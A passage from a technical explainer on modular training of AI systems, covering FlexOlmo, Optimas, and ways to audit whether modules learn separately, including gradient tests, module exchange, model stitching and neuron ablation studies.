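Experts trained this way have never been used together. Suppose the router gives the public expert a score of 1 and a medical expert a score of 2 for some token. A softmax turns these into weights of 27% and 73%. If the developers then add a legal expert that also scores 1, the medical expert's weight falls to 58%, although nobody trained the medical and legal experts to work in combination. FlexOlmo makes this manageable by training each expert alongside the same frozen public model, which keeps the experts' outputs compatible and their scores roughly comparable.

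An earlier method, Branch-Train-MiX (2024), also trains experts separately but then fine-tunes the combined model so that the router can learn. That step needs data from every subject in one place, and it lets the experts adapt to each other.

Shi and colleagues tested models with up to 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion were active for each token, on 31 tasks. Adding the separately trained experts to the public model improved its results by a relative 41% on average. The combined model also did better than an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. This doesn't show that separate training would match a joint model trained for longer. Separately trained experts also cannot learn to divide a problem that needs two of them at once.

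In FlexOlmo, an owner can withdraw an expert at any time, and the rest of the model keeps working without further training. But a replacement has to come from the same public model, because an expert must read and write that model's internal numbers. FlexOlmo freezes this interface without anyone having to describe what the numbers mean.

### Local rewards that follow the global one

These methods all need access to the modules' weights, but a compound AI system may include a closed language model with an editable prompt, a search tool with a few settings and a small model that developers can train. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) learns a separate reward for each component. It then tunes each component to maximise that reward with whatever method suits the component, such as rewriting the prompt, testing different settings or reinforcement learning.

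A local reward is useful only if raising it also improves the final result. To learn such a reward, Optimas compares two possible outputs of one component, runs the rest of the system on each and notes which leads to the better result. It then trains the reward r to prefer that output, using the loss

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

where σ is the sigmoid function. In the Suez example, suppose the retriever's reward is 0.2 for the passage about the opening and 0.6 for the one about the digging. The system answers correctly with the first passage and wrongly with the second, so the reward has them the wrong way round and the loss is 0.91. If training raises the first passage's reward to 1 more than the second's, the loss falls to 0.31. From then on, the developers can judge the retriever's choices without running the language model each time.

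The reward goes out of date when other components change. For example, a better language model may be able to use passages that confused the old one. Optimas therefore keeps making new comparisons and adjusting the rewards as the system learns. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.92% over strong alternatives on five systems, for tasks including multi-step questions, programming and product recommendations.

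Optimas still assigns credit across modules, even though no gradient passes between them, because the retriever's reward depends on what the language model did with each passage. If the language model tends to misread long passages, the retriever will learn to prefer short ones, even when a long passage contains the answer. Optimas is therefore at L3, like the earlier system in which every module learned from one shared score, although a learned reward gives each module more information than that score did.

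### What each method secures

| Method | What it blocks | What it lets through | Cost | Gradient isolation | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge insulation | The action expert's loss, on its way to the backbone | The backbone's keys and values; a separate action-token loss for the backbone | About 20% more training computation, and worse control in several tests | Yes | Partly: a new expert can use the same backbone, but a new backbone needs a new expert |
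| Gradient routing | Gradients from chosen data to chosen parameters | The whole forward pass, and the global loss wherever the mask allows | Labels for some data, and some general ability | No | No, but developers can remove a region |
| FlexOlmo | Each owner's loss, on its way to other experts and the public model | Internal numbers in the public model's fixed format | A larger model, and no learned cooperation between private experts | Yes, between experts | Partly: experts can come and go if they share the same public model |
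| Optimas | All gradients between components | The global result, through learned local rewards | Repeated runs of the whole system to keep the rewards current | Yes, but credit still crosses | Not secured: components adapt to their partners |

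## How can one find out at which level a system learns?

A stop-gradient between modules doesn't change the forward pass, so two systems can give identical answers even if only one of them has it. To tell them apart, an auditor has to look at how the developers trained them, or change one part and see what happens to the rest.

Borotschnig lists five checks for R4, his rule that credit must stay inside module boundaries. Three apply to the system as built:

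- No gradient crosses a module boundary.
- Each module has its own optimiser.
- Changing module A does not make module B drift while the losses stay fixed.

The other two look for links that training may have left between modules. An auditor examines past training objectives for anything that rewarded integration, and checks the frozen weights for signs that the modules still depend on each other.

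Borotschnig calls all of these "preliminary audit indicators", and nobody appears to have published a test that applies them to a trained system. He applies them only on paper, to variations of his own agent. One variation gives the agent a "mood", a running average of its recent affect. He argues that a fixed average satisfies R4, but that if developers train the agent with it, gradients must not flow back through the average to earlier time steps. He describes each check in only a few words, though the two-module example shows that the details matter a lot.

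### Gradients and optimisers

To test for gradients between modules, the auditor computes one loss at a time, runs the backward pass and checks that the gradient is exactly zero on every parameter outside that loss's module. In the original example, the output loss gives A a gradient of 12 without a stop-gradient and 0 with one.

Joint training ended at a ≈ 0.169 and b ≈ 2.963, where the output meets its target. The error is zero, so A's gradient is also zero, even though nothing blocks the path. An auditor who tested with the training example would wrongly conclude that there was a barrier. Changing the target from 1 to 0 makes the error 1 and A's gradient 1 · 2.963 · 2 ≈ 5.9. Auditors should therefore test with deliberately wrong targets, or trace the computation for any open path.

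Credit can also cross between modules without a gradient. A test for gradients between modules would not detect a reward shared by all modules, or SOLO's shared readout. The auditor therefore also needs to list every quantity that enters a module's update and find out where it came from.

Separate optimisers are weak evidence that modules learn separately, since each optimiser can still use gradients from the global loss. A shared optimiser can also link modules even when no gradients pass between them, because training programs often limit the combined size of all the gradients an optimiser handles. Suppose the limit is 1, module A's gradient has size 3 and module B's has size 4. Their combined size is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the optimiser divides both by 5, and A's becomes 0.6. If B's gradient jumps to 40, A's shrinks to about 0.07, although A and its loss haven't changed.

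### Changing one module and watching the other

Suppose the input x is 2, the target is 1, and both modules are correct, with a = 0.5 and b = 1. A stop-gradient separates them, and B is still learning from the output loss. An auditor changes a to 0.25 and holds it there. A's output, z, falls from 1 to 0.5, and B learns b = 2, which brings the final output back to 1.

B has drifted, although no gradient crossed the boundary. The two modules are coupled through data, because B's gradient is its error times z, and A determines z. R4 does not forbid this, since B learned only from the error in its own output, but the drift makes B harder to reuse. If the auditor restores the correct A, the output is 2 instead of 1, and the loss is 0.5.

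The auditor can separate coupling through data from coupling through gradients by recording A's outputs before the change and training B on the recording. In the example, z and b then both stay at 1. If B changed anyway, something other than A's outputs would have to be affecting it.

The auditor can also change B and watch A. If the auditor sets b to 3 and holds it there, A stays at 0.5 with the stop-gradient but moves towards 1/6 without it. This works because data flow only from A to B. In an agent, the controller's actions also affect the perception module's next inputs, so perception could drift even with a stop-gradient. The auditor would again need recorded inputs to rule this out.

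B's drift also depends on its loss. B's specification is to pass z on unchanged, so its loss could be ½(bz − z)². With this loss, b stays at 1 whatever A sends.

### Exchanging a module

Once developers freeze the weights, no module can drift and no update uses a gradient, so the system passes both tests no matter how it was trained. Replacing a module can still reveal dependence left over from joint training. When a correct A is placed beside the jointly trained B, the output is 2.963 instead of 1, a loss of ½ · 1.963² ≈ 1.93. If B was trained alone behind a stop-gradient, the same replacement gives a loss of 0.

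| How the modules learned | Can a gradient update A? | Does B move if A changes? | Loss with a correct A, before B relearns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly, still learning | Yes | Yes | 1.93 |
| Jointly, then frozen | No | No | 1.93 |
| B alone, still learning | No | Yes | 0 |
| B alone, then frozen | No | No | 0 |

The auditor should replace each module in turn, because replacing different modules can give different results. Combining a correct B with the jointly trained A gives an output of 0.34 and a loss of only 0.22.

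In a real system, a replacement module may simply be better or worse than the original. Testing all four combinations of old and new modules helps separate this effect from gains that depend on having both new modules. CoRAG's jointly trained reranker added 0.5 points on PopQA with the original generator and 1.2 points with the jointly trained one, so 0.7 points of the gain depend on having both. Over the four question sets, that part ranges from 0.2 to 3.4 points.

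But such a difference doesn't prove that the modules were trained together. Lawton's retriever and generator also gained more together than apart, and Mahinpei's digit system would fail an exchange test, though neither pair was trained jointly. An exchange test shows whether a module can be replaced, but it doesn't show how the module learned.

### When the replacement needs an adapter

A module can be exchanged directly only if its replacement uses the same interface. Inside large models, the interface is usually a long list of numbers that nobody has specified, so another model's layers won't fit. Researchers get around this with model stitching. They connect the early layers of one model (the sender) to the later layers of another (the receiver), freeze both, and train only a small adapter between them, called the stitch. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang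 and colleagues, 2026) defines two models as stitchable if the combination is about as accurate as the receiver.

The stitch can hide the dependence that an auditor is looking for. Suppose we connect the correct A to the jointly trained B with a stitch that multiplies z by a learned number. Training sets this number to about 0.34, which returns the output to 1 and removes the loss of 1.93. B still depends on a shrunken z, which the stitch now provides. The auditor can detect this dependence here by checking the learned number, which would be 1 if z had kept its specified meaning.

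In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to recognise greyscale handwritten digits. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using only colour patches to train and test the stitch. The combined network reached 100% accuracy on the patches, which contained no shapes, compared with the digit network's 99.0% on digits. Stitching also worked when random vectors in ten clusters replaced the colour network. A successful stitch therefore doesn't show that the receiving network is getting the kind of information it learned to use.

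Failure is just as hard to interpret. Mai and colleagues stitched two large image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, after the second of their 24 layers. Training the stitch directly on the classification task gave 25.1% accuracy. With the same models and stitch position, accuracy rose to 51.7% when they first trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's final internal features.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that training a stitch on the final output can be too lenient, while matching activations at the stitch can be too strict. It proposes matching the receiver's activations at every layer from the stitch to the second-to-last.

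Controls can show how much the stitch itself contributes to performance. Mai and colleagues put the same kind of stitch inside a single model and found that combinations of two models did better than this control. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using a randomly initialised network as the sender, since any success would then come largely from training the stitch.

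Language models can also be partly compatible without any joint training. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) connected the first half of GPT-2 small to the later layers of GPT-2 medium, using a stitch that only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. The combined model's prediction loss was 3.08, about the same as the small model's 3.07 but worse than the medium model's 2.77. The same approach worked less well when they connected the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 to the 9-billion-parameter version, where the loss was 3.28, higher than either model's alone.

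### Looking for modules in trained weights

A different approach is to look for separate parts inside a finished network. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a way to find the weights that a network needs for a particular job:

1. Freeze the trained network and choose a job, such as half of its original task.
2. Give every weight an on/off switch with a learnable probability of being on, initially 0.9.
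3. Sample the switches, run the network on the job and use the loss to adjust the probabilities. A straight-through estimator passes the gradient back through the on/off choice.
4. Add a penalty for keeping switches on, so that the network keeps only what the job needs.
5. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above one half.

In one experiment, a network had to add each of two pairs of two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Csordás and colleagues trained a weight mask to pick out the weights used for the first sum, then inverted the mask to remove exactly those weights.

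| Network | Weights kept | First sum correct | Second sum correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM) | All | 100% | 100% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | Those for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | All except those | 2% | 100% |
| Feedforward | All except those | 20% | 94% |

The networks were trained as a whole on the full task, yet they learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. Reusing one set would have been more efficient. Separable parts are therefore not evidence that credit was assigned within each part alone.

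Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that mask inversion works only when two jobs use entirely different weights, because removing shared weights damages both.

### The same search in large language models

Researchers now run similar tests on large language models, usually by disabling neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. They gave each model pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate each neuron's contribution, they multiplied the difference in its activity between the two problems by how much the model's preference for one answer over the other changes per unit of that activity. If the activity differs by 0.5 and the preference changes by 0.2 per unit, the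 estimated contribution is 0.1.

They then replaced the activity of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with the values from the alternative problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. GPT-2, which couldn't solve the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from the vocabulary of the test questions.

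In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) found a more limited separation in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each neuron responded to different kinds of text, switched off the most selective 2%, and compared the damage with that from switching off as many random neurons. Spanish, Chinese, English and computer code each had their own neurons, and switching off one set barely affected the other three kinds of text. Academic subjects had no such neurons. None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in one subject area.

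Yet a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the models' internal activity with over 85% accuracy. So information can be easy to read from a network even when no separate part of the network is devoted to it. This matters for Borotschnig's audits, because he suggests using similar classifiers to detect self-representation and autobiographical content.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text. Chinese and computer code use largely different tokens, so they update different weights, while biology and physics questions use mostly the same English words. The names of the parts can also mislead, since switching off the "code" neurons lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons.

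The two studies differ in their models, tasks and ways of choosing neurons, so they don't directly contradict each other. Tests on single neurons can also miss modules. If one function uses the sum of two neurons' activity and another uses the difference, disabling either neuron damages both functions, but removing only the sum damages just the first. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) found this kind of separation in vision models, language models and recurrent networks. In language models, for example, grammar and meaning could be disrupted separately, although the two used overlapping neurons.

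All these language models were trained end to end, and the apparent divisions within them varied with the data, the tasks and the search method. None of these searches can show how credit passed through a model during training.

Borotschnig also warns that if a system might be conscious, disabling parts of it as a test would raise questions of consent and welfare similar to those in biological research.

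### What an outsider can check

How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer shares.

| Access | Possible checks | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Replace retrieved documents or tool results, if the product allows it | Whether a change in behaviour comes from weights, memory or a new release |
| Weights and a way to run them | Exchange modules, train stitches and masks, and confirm that weights stay fixed in use | Which losses updated which modules |
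| Training code as well | Test gradients, optimisers and drift | Whether earlier stages used different code |
| Full training records | Trace every loss, data source and set of starting weights | Whether the records are complete |

It is fairly easy to check whether a deployed system is at L0 if one has access to its files. A checksum is a short code computed from the whole weights file, and it will almost certainly change if any weight changes.

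Finding out how a system learned before release is much harder. An outsider with the weights can run a backward pass to see whether a gradient could cross a boundary, but this doesn't show whether the developers blocked it during training. The gradient barrier in knowledge insulation, for example, leaves no explicit record in the weights.

The final training code is not enough either, because developers change settings during training. The last settings for Kimi's orchestrator would show only a reward for task success, and those for one of X Square Robot's models would not show the gradient barrier used early in training. An auditor needs the settings for every stage and the origin of the data, because data can also carry credit between modules. The auditor also needs to know where the starting weights came from, because a module that now learns alone may have begun as part of a jointly trained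 system.

Sometimes one can find out only from the training records. When A's local loss is added to the global loss, joint training can end at a = 0.5 and b = 1, the same values that separate training reaches, so no test of those values could show which method produced them.
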